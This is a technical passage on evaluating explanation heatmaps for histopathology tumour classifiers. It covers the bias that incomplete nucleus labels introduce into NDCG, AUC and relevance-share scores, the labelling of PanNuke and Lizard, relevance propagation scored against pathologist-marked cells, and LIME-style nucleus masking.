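Scoring only the labelled patches removes the first four, which are unlabelled. The three epithelial patches move to the top, and NDCG@3, a ranking score that gives earlier positions more weight, is 1, the maximum. Counting unlabelled patches as wrong keeps those four at the top, so none of the top three counts as supporting the class and NDCG@3 is 0.

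Which score is right depends on what the four patches contain:

| Epithelial patches among the four | Epithelial patches in total ($n$) | True NDCG@$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.45 to 0.68, depending on which two |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the four patches hold unmarked epithelial nuclei, the model has ranked every epithelial patch above every other patch. If they hold empty stroma, the connective tissue between the glands, the model has ranked stroma above epithelium. The labels are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which is true.

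The same uncertainty applies to the score of 0.847 that Early and colleagues obtained by giving the attention model one patch at a time. It measures only how well the model sorts the labelled patches, so it does not show whether the patches with the highest relevance in the whole image were epithelial.

### Hidden positives and the AUC

The AUC can also measure agreement with the labels by comparing the relevance of randomly chosen positives, such as epithelial nuclei, with that of randomly chosen negatives. Suppose an experimenter counts every unlabelled place as a negative, and a share $p$ of all negatives are really positives.

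Let $A$ be the true AUC. In a random comparison, the negative is genuine with probability $1-p$, and the labelled positive then has the higher relevance with probability $A$. With probability $p$, the negative is a hidden positive. If labels are missing at random, hidden and labelled positives have the same distribution of relevance, so the labelled one comes out ahead half the time. This gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-p)\,A + \frac{p}{2}$$

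With a true AUC of 0.90 and $p = 0.3$, the measured AUC is $0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78$. Even a perfect explanation would reach only 0.85.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to comparisons between methods:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-p)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Missing labels shrink the gap between every method's score and chance by the same factor, so on the same images and labels the best method should still rank first, though by a smaller margin. Scores from two datasets with different values of $p$ are not comparable.

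Missing labels lower the measured AUC most in tissue with a high proportion of target cells, because $p$ rises with that proportion even when the share of missing labels stays the same. Suppose an image has 100 epithelial nuclei and 100 others, and experts skipped a quarter of the epithelial ones. The 25 hidden positives are among 125 apparent negatives, so $p$ is 0.2. With 300 epithelial nuclei and 100 others, the same rate of omission puts 75 hidden positives among 175 apparent negatives. This raises $p$ to 0.43, and a true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.73.

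### The share of relevance on labelled nuclei

Another way to check a heatmap is to add up the relevance that falls on the target nuclei and divide it by the total. Let $S$ be the true share, $a$ the share of the image area that the target nuclei cover, and $c$ the fraction of them with a label. If labels are missing at random, the labelled nuclei are expected to hold $cS$ of the relevance on $ca$ of the area. The share shrinks with the labelled fraction, but the ratio does not:

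$$\frac{cS}{ca} = \frac{S}{a}$$

Suppose the target nuclei receive 60% of the relevance and cover 20% of the area, a ratio of 3. If experts labelled only a quarter of them, the labelled nuclei would receive 15% of the relevance and cover 5% of the area, so the ratio would still be 3. Someone who looked only at the 15% might conclude that the classifier hardly uses these nuclei. The expected ratio is exactly 3 if all the nuclei are the same size and approximately 3 otherwise. With few labelled nuclei, the ratio will also vary considerably from image to image.

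*Cutting out the middleman* (Veta, van Diest and Pluim, 2016) uses a dataset that comes close to meeting the assumption. In each one-square-millimetre image of breast cancer, an expert outlined about 100 nuclei chosen by systematic random sampling. At the density of Adjadj and colleagues' annotated regions, a square millimetre would hold about 10,000 nuclei, so roughly 1% would have an outline. The share of relevance inside those outlines would be close to zero for any classifier, but the ratio of that share to the outlines' area would still be informative.

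### When the difficult cells have no label

The labelled nuclei in most datasets are not a random sample. Annotators can easily skip a nucleus that is blurred, overlaps another or is hard to classify. Requiring at least two pathologists to mark a nucleus, as Adjadj and colleagues did for their validation regions, also tends to exclude ambiguous nuclei.

To see the effect on relevance, suppose that half of the target nuclei in the same image, by area, are clear and half are ambiguous, and that the clear nuclei hold 50% of the relevance and the ambiguous ones 10%.

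| Nuclei with a label | Share of relevance | Share of area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| A random half | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| The clear half | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| The ambiguous half | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

When only the clear half of the target nuclei are labelled, the ratio rises from 3 to 5. Dividing the share by the labelled fraction to correct for the missing labels increases the error. The share becomes 0.50 divided by one half, or 1.00, which would mean that all the relevance lay on the target nuclei.

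The AUC formula fails in the same way. Suppose relevance separates the labelled positives from true negatives with an AUC of 0.90, and the hidden, harder positives with an AUC of 0.60. If a quarter of all positives are hidden, the true AUC is $0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.825$. Leaving out the unlabelled places gives 0.90. If 30% of the unlabelled places are hidden positives ($p = 0.3$) and a labelled positive outranks a hidden one with probability 0.85, counting the unlabelled places as negatives gives $0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.885$. Both procedures overstate the agreement, whereas counting unlabelled places as negatives understated it when labels were missing at random.

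The error can also go the other way. An annotator may label only a few of the obvious tumour cells in a dense sheet, so that the unlabelled cells are the easy ones. An experimenter who does not know why labels are missing cannot be sure of the direction of the error.

### How PanNuke and Lizard got their labels

PanNuke is still a standard test set for networks that outline and classify nuclei. *Adapting SAM to Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification via Cooperative Fine-Grained Refinement*, from March 2026, uses its 7,904 images, which contain 24 labelled nuclei each on average. The completeness of the labels depends partly on a network, although Gamper and colleagues, who built the dataset, call it "exhaustively annotated". They trained a first detector on 106 image regions and a first classifier on about 47,000 examples from existing datasets, which they had relabelled to fit PanNuke's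 nucleus types. Pathologists then worked from the network's detections in seven rounds of correction, so a nucleus that the network missed every time could be unlabelled.

Some of PanNuke's labelling conventions also matter for a tumour classifier. Gamper and colleagues put dead cells in a non-neoplastic class, even though these cells can come from a tumour. They also count atypical cells as non-neoplastic, though they acknowledge that some researchers may disagree. A classifier that relied on dead tumour cells would score badly against these labels even if every nucleus were labelled.

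The colon dataset Lizard is more than twice as large, with 495,179 nuclei in 291 image regions. Graham, Jahanifar and colleagues (2021), in *Lizard*, built it in four stages:

1. They trained the network HoVer-Net on the colon part of PanNuke and ran it on the new images. With the help of two pathologists they corrected regions where it did poorly, added these to the training data and repeated the process.
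2. Where an outline was still poor, they placed a point on the nucleus and let the program NuClick redraw it. They corrected the remaining bad outlines by hand.
3. A second network divided the inflammatory cells into lymphocytes, plasma cells, neutrophils and eosinophils, again with rounds of correction and retraining.
4. Two pathologists helped to review the types of all the nuclei and change those that were wrong.

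To build Lizard, Graham and colleagues reused some of PanNuke's colon images but discarded their labels, and they warn that PanNuke's semi-automatic outlines may be unsatisfactory for difficult nuclei. But they trained their first network on PanNuke labels, so some of the same errors may remain after the corrections. They also merged neoplastic and normal epithelial nuclei into one class to make the review easier. Researchers can therefore use Lizard to test whether a model responds to epithelium, but not whether it distinguishes cancerous from healthy epithelium.

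To measure the quality of the types, they gave 1,800 nuclei, 300 of each type, to one consultant pathologist and two trainees. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.61 to 0.65 for pairs of pathologists and 0.64 to 0.67 for a pathologist and the dataset. With six equally common types, chance agreement is about one sixth, so two pathologists chose the same type for roughly 67 to 70% of the nuclei. Pathologists agreed best on epithelial cells and most often confused lymphocytes with plasma cells.

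Agreement on an ordinary sample would probably be higher, because neutrophils and eosinophils made up a third of the test but are under 2% of the dataset, while epithelial nuclei are about half of it. The pathologists also saw only a square about 48 microns wide around each nucleus and could not zoom out. However, the test could not reveal missing nuclei, because it used only nuclei that were already in the dataset and measured disagreement about their types.

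Wrong types reduce the AUC in much the same way as missing labels. If a share $q$ of the labelled positives are really negatives, and the errors are unrelated to relevance, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-p-q)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With 10% errors in each group, a true AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.82.

### Masking unlabelled pixels and filling in labels

The simplest remedy is to mask unlabelled places, or leave them out of the calculation. In *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023) did this when evaluating a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each pixel, but not when training it. They studied necrosis in rat livers from drug safety tests, where pathologists had outlined only some of the dead tissue. For training, they treated every unlabelled pixel as healthy. This was wrong in places, but networks trained only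 on annotated pixels did substantially worse, probably because the annotations supplied too few examples of healthy tissue. Masking unlabelled pixels during evaluation meant that the network was not penalised for finding necrosis that nobody had outlined.

Feng, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Nucleus Detection With Partially Labeled Exemplars*, show how much missing labels can harm training. They deleted 75% of the labels at random from 60 fully labelled fluorescence images. A standard detector trained on the remaining labels missed most nuclei, although its precision barely fell. Their modified detector ignores pixels outside the labelled nuclei when it learns to find centres, and it predicts where the unlabelled nuclei are so that training doesn't treat them as background. They tested it on 23 fully labelled images, using detection accuracy averaged over increasingly strict overlap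 thresholds.

| Training data | Labels | Detector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, all nuclei labelled | 2,120 | Standard | 0.464 |
| Whole images, a quarter of nuclei labelled | 525 | Modified | 0.435 |
| A quarter of each image, all nuclei labelled | 676 | Standard | 0.384 |

Scattered labels worked better for training than small, completely labelled crops, but the crops would be more useful for checking an explanation because they contain no ambiguous places. Researchers could also use the deletion experiment to test an explanation score. They could compute the score on fully labelled H&E images, delete either random labels or the difficult ones, and record how much the score changes in each case.

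Masking weakens a check of an explanation because it removes the places where a classifier might be relying on the wrong tissue, as with the four top patches in the worked example. Bertolini and colleagues masked less when they compared heatmaps with the pathologists' outlines. They left out tiles without outlined necrosis, but in the remaining tiles they counted every unlabelled pixel as a miss. Between 40 and 50% of the highlighted area fell inside the outlines. They attribute this to the classifier responding to the border between healthy and dead tissue, which would put about half of the highlighted area on each side. Their example heatmaps support this explanation, but necrosis that nobody outlined would also lower the figure.

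They then filled in the missing labels with the segmentation network's predictions, and the overlap rose to about 55%. This rise would be expected if some necrosis had no outline, but it isn't conclusive because the second comparison also included tiles without any outlines. The network is also an imperfect reference. Its recall on annotated pixels was 0.71, so it missed about 29% of the pixels it should have found.

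Veta and colleagues filled in labels for a different reason. They needed examples of background to train a network to find nuclei and measure their area. So few nuclei were outlined that a random unlabelled patch could easily have contained a nucleus. They therefore ran an older segmentation program, assumed it had found every nucleus, and drew 40,000 background patches per image from the remaining areas.

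Using a segmentation program to fill in missing labels is risky if the program and the classifier make the same mistakes. For example, both may miss pale nuclei. The filled-in labels would then omit those nuclei, and the classifier's heatmap would match the labels more closely than it should.

### Labelling a few tiles completely, and bounds for the rest

A pathologist can remove the ambiguity in a few tiles by labelling every nucleus in them. Some comparisons of pixel relevance with marked cells use such tiles, which can also help correct a score from a larger, incomplete dataset. Suppose the pathologist examines 200 apparent negatives and finds that 60 are positives. The estimate of $p$ is 0.30, with a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.36. For that range, solving the AUC formula for $A$ turns a measured 0.78 into a true AUC between 0.87 and 0.94. The real uncertainty is larger, because neighbouring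 nuclei resemble each other and the correction assumes that labels are missing at random.

The experimenter can avoid that assumption by computing the score under the least and most favourable contents of the unlabelled places and reporting both as bounds. Suppose labelled target nuclei receive 45% of the relevance, other labelled places 15% and unlabelled places 40%. The true share on target nuclei then lies between 45%, if the unlabelled places contain no target nuclei, and 85%, if they contain only target nuclei.

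In the ten-patch example, NDCG can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the labels provide no information about it. If the four unlabelled patches were at the bottom of the ranking instead of the top, NDCG would be at least 0.64. It would be lowest if exactly three of the four were epithelial, because the top six positions would then hold only three of the six epithelial patches.

Wide bounds also show where more labels would help most. In the original ranking, a pathologist would need to check only four patches to determine whether the score is 1, 0 or in between. When researchers compare several explanation methods, the pathologist should check the top unlabelled patches from every method. Checking only one method's top patches would mainly find unlabelled epithelial nuclei in places that method had ranked highly, which would favour it over the others.

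## Pixel relevance compared with the cells a pathologist marked

When a pathologist labels every identifiable cell in a tile, researchers can check whether a heatmap assigns more relevance to the cancer cells than to the cells around them. Hägele and colleagues did this in 2020 with five tiles each of melanoma, breast cancer and lung cancer.

Their slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data from many sites. A pathologist outlined areas of tumour and other tissue, and the researchers cut these areas into patches of 200 by 200 pixels labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". They trained a separate GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from the mid-2010s, for each type of cancer, starting from a version pretrained on photographs. They reserved a fifth of the patients for testing.

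| | Melanoma | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 38 | 72 | 39 |
| Patches | 26,746 | 2,748 | 13,165 |
| Share labelled tumour | 71.6% | 84.0% | 36.5% |
| Weighted F1-score | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cells marked in the five tiles | 3,961 | 1,803 | 2,722 |
| Cancer cells among them | 2,247 | 820 | 1,650 |

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size. If the breast test set had the same mix of classes as the full data, a classifier that called every patch "tumour" would score 0.77.

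The five tiles measured 1,000 to 2,000 pixels on a side. The pathologist marked cells with points and outlined blood vessels, necrosis and artefacts. The pathologist also skipped cells that were too ambiguous to identify, which may have raised the scores.

### Relevance propagation step by step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output for "cancer" and divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, according to how much each contributed.

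Let $x_i$ be the activity of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ its contribution to $j$. For the last layer, which turns features into class scores, Hägele and colleagues used the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 1$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j$$

The $\varepsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming huge when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. It also absorbs a little relevance, so the total is only approximately constant. For the convolutional layers they used the αβ-rule, which separates positive contributions $z^+$ from negative ones $z^-$:

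$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z^+_{i'j}} + \beta \frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z^-_{i'j}} \right) R_j$$

They set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which removes the second term. Relevance then flows back only to neurons that raised the activity of neuron $j$.

A made-up network has three inputs, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output. If a hidden neuron's sum is negative, its activity is 0.

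| Input | Activity | Weight to A | Weight to B | Relevance | Output without this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer nucleus | 2 | 2 | −1 | 5.60 | −3 |
| Lymphocyte | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 6 |
| Connective tissue | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.29 | 10 |

The activity of A is $4 + 1 - 1 = 4$, and that of B is $-2 + 2 + 1 = 1$. With output weights of 2 for A and −1 for B, the output is $8 - 1 = 7$. Relevance propagation then takes three steps:

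1. The ε-rule divides by $7 + 1 = 8$. A receives $\tfrac{8}{8} \times 7 = 7$ and B receives $-\tfrac{1}{8} \times 7 = -0.875$.
2. A's positive contributions were 4 from the cancer nucleus and 1 from the lymphocyte, so its relevance splits into 5.6 and 1.4.
3. B's positive contributions were 2 from the lymphocyte and 1 from the connective tissue, so its relevance splits into −0.58 and −0.29.

The lymphocyte's relevance is $1.4 - 0.58 = 0.82$. Relevance ranks the inputs in the same order as removing them one at a time would, but the sizes differ. Removing the connective tissue would raise the output from 7 to 10, yet its relevance is only −0.29, because the rule for the convolutional layers leaves out the tissue's inhibiting effect on A.

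With these settings, a pixel can receive negative relevance only through a feature that counts against cancer in the last layer. That layer also introduces the distinction between the classes. In the layers below, relevance goes to whatever activated the features, which in stained tissue is often a dark nucleus with a sharp edge. Other rules would produce different heatmaps. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, a study of object recognition in difficult images, uses four different rules in successive parts of a 19-layer network.

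### From a heatmap to a ROC curve

Hägele and colleagues joined the patch heatmaps into one heatmap for each whole tile. They divided all the heatmaps by one overall maximum instead of rescaling each to its own, so a patch with weak evidence stayed faint. This avoids the problem with rescaled attention maps, which have bright regions even on a tumour-free slide.

They then set all negative relevance to zero and averaged the rest in a circle around each marked cell, as wide as an average cancer cell. For each threshold, they calculated the share of cancer cells and the share of other structures with averages above it. Plotting the first share against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC.

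Suppose four cancer cells have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, and four other cells have scores of 0.05, 0, 0 and 0. Every cancer cell outranks every other cell, so the AUC is 1. If the three zeros are replaced by lymphocytes with scores of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12, a threshold of 0.25 still includes three cancer cells and no false positives. But any threshold low enough to include the fourth cancer cell also includes all three lymphocytes, so the AUC falls to 0.81.

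For all three cancers, the AUC was clearly above 0.5, the value for uniform and random heatmaps. The breast and lung classifiers had high AUCs and curves of similar shape, while the melanoma classifier did worse. In an enlarged example, relevance was highest on nuclei, particularly their membranes and nucleoli, and on cytoplasm.

A uniform heatmap is an easy baseline to beat, however, because the circle is the same size for every cell. Suppose the circle is 16 microns across, and a heatmap gives every nucleus a relevance of 1 and everything else 0. A lymphocyte with a nucleus 8 microns across scores 0.25, because the nucleus fills a quarter of the circle. A cancer cell with a nucleus 12 microns across scores 0.56. The heatmap ranks the cancer cell higher even though it contains no information about cancer. The effect would be weaker in dense groups of lymphocytes, where neighbouring nuclei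 would fill more of each circle. Scoring a plain mask of all nuclei would have shown how much of the AUC comes from nuclear size alone.

The AUC also depends only on the marked structures. A network could place most of its relevance on unmarked connective tissue and still reach an AUC of 1, as long as every marked cancer cell had more relevance than every other marked structure. Because each outlined area counts as a single structure, a large necrotic area has no more weight than one lymphocyte. The melanoma tiles contain about 1,700 cells that are not cancer cells, so placing the highest relevance across a whole necrotic area would lower a heatmap's AUC by less than 0.001.

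### Lymphocytes in two melanoma tiles

Hägele and colleagues traced the weaker melanoma result to two of the five tiles. These contained tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, which had received small but positive relevance. This flattened the curve at low thresholds, as in the example with four lymphocyte-free scores followed by three lymphocyte scores. Without the two tiles, the AUC rose to 0.94.

The increase identifies the cause, but 0.94 is not a fair estimate for melanoma in general, because the researchers chose which tiles to leave out after seeing the scores. The AUCs are also uncertain because the nearly 4,000 marked cells come from only five tiles, and two of these were enough to change the result.

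The network may have learnt to treat lymphocytes as a sign of cancer. The training labels would encourage this, since a patch from an outlined tumour area is labelled "tumour" even if some of its cells are lymphocytes. But the relevance assigned to lymphocytes could also be a side effect of the explanation method. GoogLeNet condenses a 200-pixel patch to a grid of roughly 7 by 7 positions, each responding to a wide surrounding area. If a position responds to a cancer cell, some of its relevance can flow back to a neighbouring lymphocyte that activated the same lower-level features. Testing the network on patches full of lymphocytes but without cancer would help to separate these explanations, because if it classified them as tumour, it would be relying on the lymphocytes.

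The amount of positive relevance also depends on the mix of training examples. In another melanoma experiment, Hägele and colleagues compared a network trained on equal numbers of tumour and other patches with one trained on 80% tumour patches. Recall for tumour rose from 0.88 to 0.92 and precision fell from 0.97 to 0.95. The second network's heatmaps were almost entirely positive, and its ROC curve showed higher recall of cancer cells. Part of the gain in cell recall could come from setting negative relevance to zero. Cancer cells with slightly negative relevance then tie with healthy cells at zero, and a general upward shift in relevance can break the tie even if the network distinguishes the cells no better.

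The task determines whether relevance on lymphocytes is a fault. *Translational deep learning models for risk stratification to predict prognosis*, a gastric cancer study from December 2025, found that its model's attention was highest in areas dense with lymphocytes. The model predicts risk, and the immune response can affect a patient's outcome, so lymphocytes may be legitimate evidence. In a classifier meant to detect cancer cells, they are a confounder.

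### Three planted faults

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks on data with known faults and examined whether the heatmaps revealed them.

The first fault was in the labels of a breast cancer dataset with 2,116 patches. Each label describes only the cell at the centre of the patch, even when the patch contains other cells. One network was trained on the full patches, so the labelled cell was always in the middle. A second was trained on random 120 by 120 pixel crops, which always included the labelled cell but in varying positions. The first network's relevance was concentrated at the centre, both in single heatmaps and in the average over 896 patches. It sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. The second network's relevance was spread more evenly, and its AUC on seven fully labelled tiles was 5% higher.

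Looking at the centre of each patch was the right strategy for the first network's labels, and became a fault only when the researchers applied the network to ordinary tissue. Cell labels on the original patches might not have exposed this fault, because the central cell of a patch labelled "cancer" is a cancer cell, so relevance on that cell agrees with the label.

The second fault was a coloured square in the corner of every cancer patch. The heatmap of a single patch was enough to reveal it, because the square is small and always in the same place. A difference in stain between hospitals is harder to detect this way because it covers the whole patch. If a network relied on darker haematoxylin, much of the relevance could fall on nuclei, and the heatmap would look as if the network had recognised cancer cells.

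For the third fault, the researchers left necrosis out of the melanoma training data and compared the resulting network with one trained on all the tissue. They used five tiles with one to five necrotic areas each. The network trained without necrosis misclassified large parts of it as cancer. Its relevance was positive on half of the areas and varied widely between them. The network trained on all the tissue had fairly constant relevance across the areas and correctly separated cancer from necrosis.

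The predicted class of each patch would also have revealed this mistake, though less precisely. Either method works only if the test includes necrotic tissue, and a team that forgets a type of tissue when collecting training data may well forget it again when choosing test tiles.

Other researchers have since used faults like these to test different explanation methods. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, a 2022 study of skin cancer, found that explanations based on groups of similar image regions could also reveal missing tissue types and features that coincide with one class.

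### Whether a good classifier uses every cancer cell

The cell-level AUC measures a classifier's quality only if a good classifier uses all the cancer cells. Hägele and colleagues state this premise and argue that, because slides are very heterogeneous, a classifier should base its decision on every occurrence of the cell type to be reliable.

But a patch label asks only whether the patch shows tumour, and a few clear cancer cells can settle that. Suppose a network gives positive relevance to a share $u$ of the cancer cells and none to any other cell. The remaining cancer cells tie with the other cells at zero and win half of those comparisons, so

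$$\text{AUC} = u + \frac{1-u}{2} = \frac{1+u}{2}$$

A network that relies only on 30% of the cancer cells would score only 0.65, even though a pathologist might not object to classifying the image from those cells.

A high score is more informative, because the same formula limits the AUC to at most $(1+u)/2$ when a share $u$ of the cancer cells has positive relevance. The AUC of 0.94 in the three melanoma tiles without infiltrating lymphocytes therefore means that at least 88% of the marked cancer cells had some positive relevance. This fits the premise, although the relevance of many of those cells may have been tiny.

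GoogLeNet's design probably contributes to this. The network averages its last feature map over all positions, so every cancer cell can add to the score. A network that kept only the maximum could reach the same decision from a single position. The researchers also computed relevance for each patch separately, so even a network that used one cell per patch would show relevance on many cells across a tile.

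Dörrich, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable convolutional neural networks for assessing head and neck cancer histopathology*, offer some evidence against the premise. They trained one network to classify tiles as tumour or non-tumour and another to assign a class to every pixel. On 21 test patients, the first classified 89.9% of tiles correctly, and the second classified 85.9% correctly when its pixel predictions were converted to tile labels. The two networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps often highlighted different regions of the same tile. The most common correlation between the networks' heatmaps was 0.23 with Grad-CAM and 0.57 with HR-CAM, which combines several layers to get a finer map.

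If both networks used every cancer cell, their heatmaps should have been more alike. But the comparison is limited because the networks had different tasks and Grad-CAM's grid had only 7 by 7 positions. The two explanation methods also often gave different results for the same network. Their most common correlation was 0.70 for the classification network and 0.37 for the other, so some of the difference between the networks' heatmaps probably comes from the methods.

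Comparing relevance with marked cells is also difficult because neighbouring tissue and the arrangement of cells can determine whether a cell is cancerous, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They measured relevance only on the cells because there is no clear way to show an arrangement in a heatmap. If a network recognises invasive cancer by the missing layer of cells around it, no pixel contains the evidence, so the relevance has to be assigned to pixels that show something else.

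### Conclusions from a few heatmaps in 2026

One heatmap is enough to reveal that a classifier relies on a mark in the corner of the image, but ruling out such faults requires much more evidence. Several papers from 2026 still conclude from a few heatmaps that a classifier uses sound features.

Cheung, Savine and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation*, trained networks on labelled images of some organs and adapted them to unlabelled images of another. They conclude that the networks learn "clinically relevant features", citing heatmaps made with integrated gradients. Their one example is a malignant breast image whose nuclei have high positive relevance. They report accuracies of 56%, 49% and 81% for three versions of the network adapted to breast tissue, where guessing would give 50%, but do not specify which version produced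 the heatmap. If it was either of the first two, the heatmap looks convincing even though the network could barely, if at all, tell malignant from benign tissue.

The method itself favours dark nuclei in this setting. Integrated gradients compares an image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, and the relevance of pixel $i$ for the output $F$ is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

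Cheung and colleagues used the average colour of the training images as the baseline. Suppose the average brightness is 0.70 and the integral is −2 for every pixel, meaning that the network responds equally to darkening anywhere. A nucleus pixel with a brightness of 0.30 gets a relevance of 0.80, and a connective tissue pixel with a brightness of 0.65 gets 0.10. The nucleus pixel gets eight times the relevance, though the network is equally sensitive to both. A heatmap of a benign image, which also has nuclei, would have been a useful comparison.

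In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* (September 2026), Sunitha and Vellingiri show Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients heatmaps for a handful of lung images and take them as evidence that the model attends to diagnostically relevant structures rather than background. They also report that the model's confidence was badly calibrated and that its uncertainty estimates did not identify its errors. They caution about the 94% accuracy because the dataset consists of altered copies of a smaller set of images, and copies of the same image can end up in both the training and the test data.

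The model separated benign tissue from cancer almost perfectly. All but one of its errors confused two cancers, with 82 adenocarcinomas classified as squamous cell carcinoma and 51 squamous cell carcinomas classified as adenocarcinoma. Both cancers can form dense groups of tumour cells, so heatmaps that highlight those cells don't explain how the model tells the two apart. If the heatmaps for the 133 confused images looked as plausible as the others, a plausible heatmap would not indicate a correct classification.

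Other papers claim less. *Deep learning–based automated detection of oral squamous cell carcinoma in histopathological images* (June 2026) calls its Grad-CAM maps biologically plausible but states that the researchers neither measured the maps' overlap with annotations nor had pathologists assess them. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) presents attention heatmaps that pathologists reviewed and calls them qualitative evidence, not pixel-level validation. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) shows the attention map for one lung cancer slide beside a pathologist's outline of the tumour.

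### Recent measurements closer to the cell

Some recent studies measure how well heatmaps agree with pathologists' annotations, but mostly for areas of tissue rather than individual cells. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compares four explanation methods by their overlap with pathologists' annotations on lymph-node patches. Costa da Silva calls this the first rigorous quantitative framework of its kind in digital pathology, although Hägele and colleagues had scored heatmaps against marked cells six years earlier. In *Machine Learning Models Using General and Tissue-Specific Feature Extractors for Accurate Subtyping*, a lung cancer study from September 2025, a pathologist outlined the tumour without having seen the model's results, so the heatmap could not influence the outline. However, the comparison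 covers only two slides.

*A Hierarchical Geometry-guided Transformer for Histological Subtyping of Primary Liver Cancer* (2025) counts five kinds of nuclei in the 10% of patches with the highest attention and finds different mixtures for different subtypes of bile duct cancer in the liver. In one subtype these patches were rich in tumour cells, and in another they were dense with epithelial cells. As with the cell counts for the HPV model, the paper gives no comparison with the remaining patches. The counts also cannot show which cells within a patch the model used.

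*Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025) produces heatmaps detailed enough to test on single cells, but evaluates them by expert judgement. Four senior and four junior pathologists from two countries ranked the heatmaps of three models. One pathologist also rated heatmaps for HER2, a protein that helps to determine breast cancer treatment, from 1 to 3 for qualities such as accuracy, specificity and clinical usefulness. Expert judgement can account for tissue context, which the ROC test cannot. But it measures how plausible the heatmaps look, and a ranking doesn't show how many lymphocytes or healthy cells received as much relevance as the tumour cells.

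## Explaining a tumour classifier nucleus by nucleus

Hägele and colleagues computed relevance for every pixel and averaged it in circles around the marked cells. In *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021) instead treated each nucleus as one unit and recorded how the classifier's output changed when they hid nuclei. Their method, Sharp-LIME, is a variant of the removal method LIME.

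Their classifier was an Inception V3, a convolutional network pretrained on photographs, which they then trained to recognise patches containing tumour cells. Most of the training patches came from lymph nodes and the rest from the breast images in PanNuke. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.82 on the internal test set and 0.87 on patches from a hospital that supplied no training data. They analysed the explanations on PanNuke, whose semi-automatic labels give the outline and type of each nucleus.

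### How LIME scores parts of an image

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work with any classifier. For an image it takes five steps:

1. Divide the image into units, usually super-pixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture.
2. Make many copies of the image and hide a random selection of units in each. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed them out, and Graziani and colleagues blacked them out.
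3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which units are visible, and give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Take each unit's coefficient in the linear model as its relevance.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is visible in copy $z$ and 0 if it is hidden, $f(z)$ the classifier's output for that copy, and $\pi(z)$ the copy's similarity to the original. The version in Sharp-LIME, known as ridge regression, chooses the coefficients $w_i$ that minimise

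$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

The term with $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients from becoming very large.

With only three units, there are eight possible copies. The scores here are made up:

| Tumour nucleus | Lymphocyte | Background | Tumour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.80 |
| visible | visible | black | 0.90 |
| visible | black | visible | 0.80 |
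| visible | black | black | 0.90 |
| black | visible | visible | 0.20 |
| black | visible | black | 0.30 |
| black | black | visible | 0.10 |
| black | black | black | 0.20 |

If all copies have equal weight and $\lambda$ is zero, a unit's coefficient is the mean score of the copies that show it minus the mean score of those that hide it. The coefficient is $0.85 - 0.20 = 0.65$ for the tumour nucleus, $0.55 - 0.50 = 0.05$ for the lymphocyte, and $0.475 - 0.575 = -0.10$ for the background. Showing the tumour nucleus therefore raises the tumour score substantially, while showing the background lowers it slightly.

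A linear model describes this network well, but it does worse when any one of several nuclei is enough to determine the classification, as with the redundant patches in the colon images. Suppose the score is 0.9 if at least one tumour nucleus is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Each tumour nucleus gets a coefficient of 0.4 when there are two, 0.05 when there are five, and less than 0.002 when there are ten, although the score still depends entirely on tumour nuclei. A small coefficient can therefore mean either that a nucleus doesn't matter or that others can replace it.

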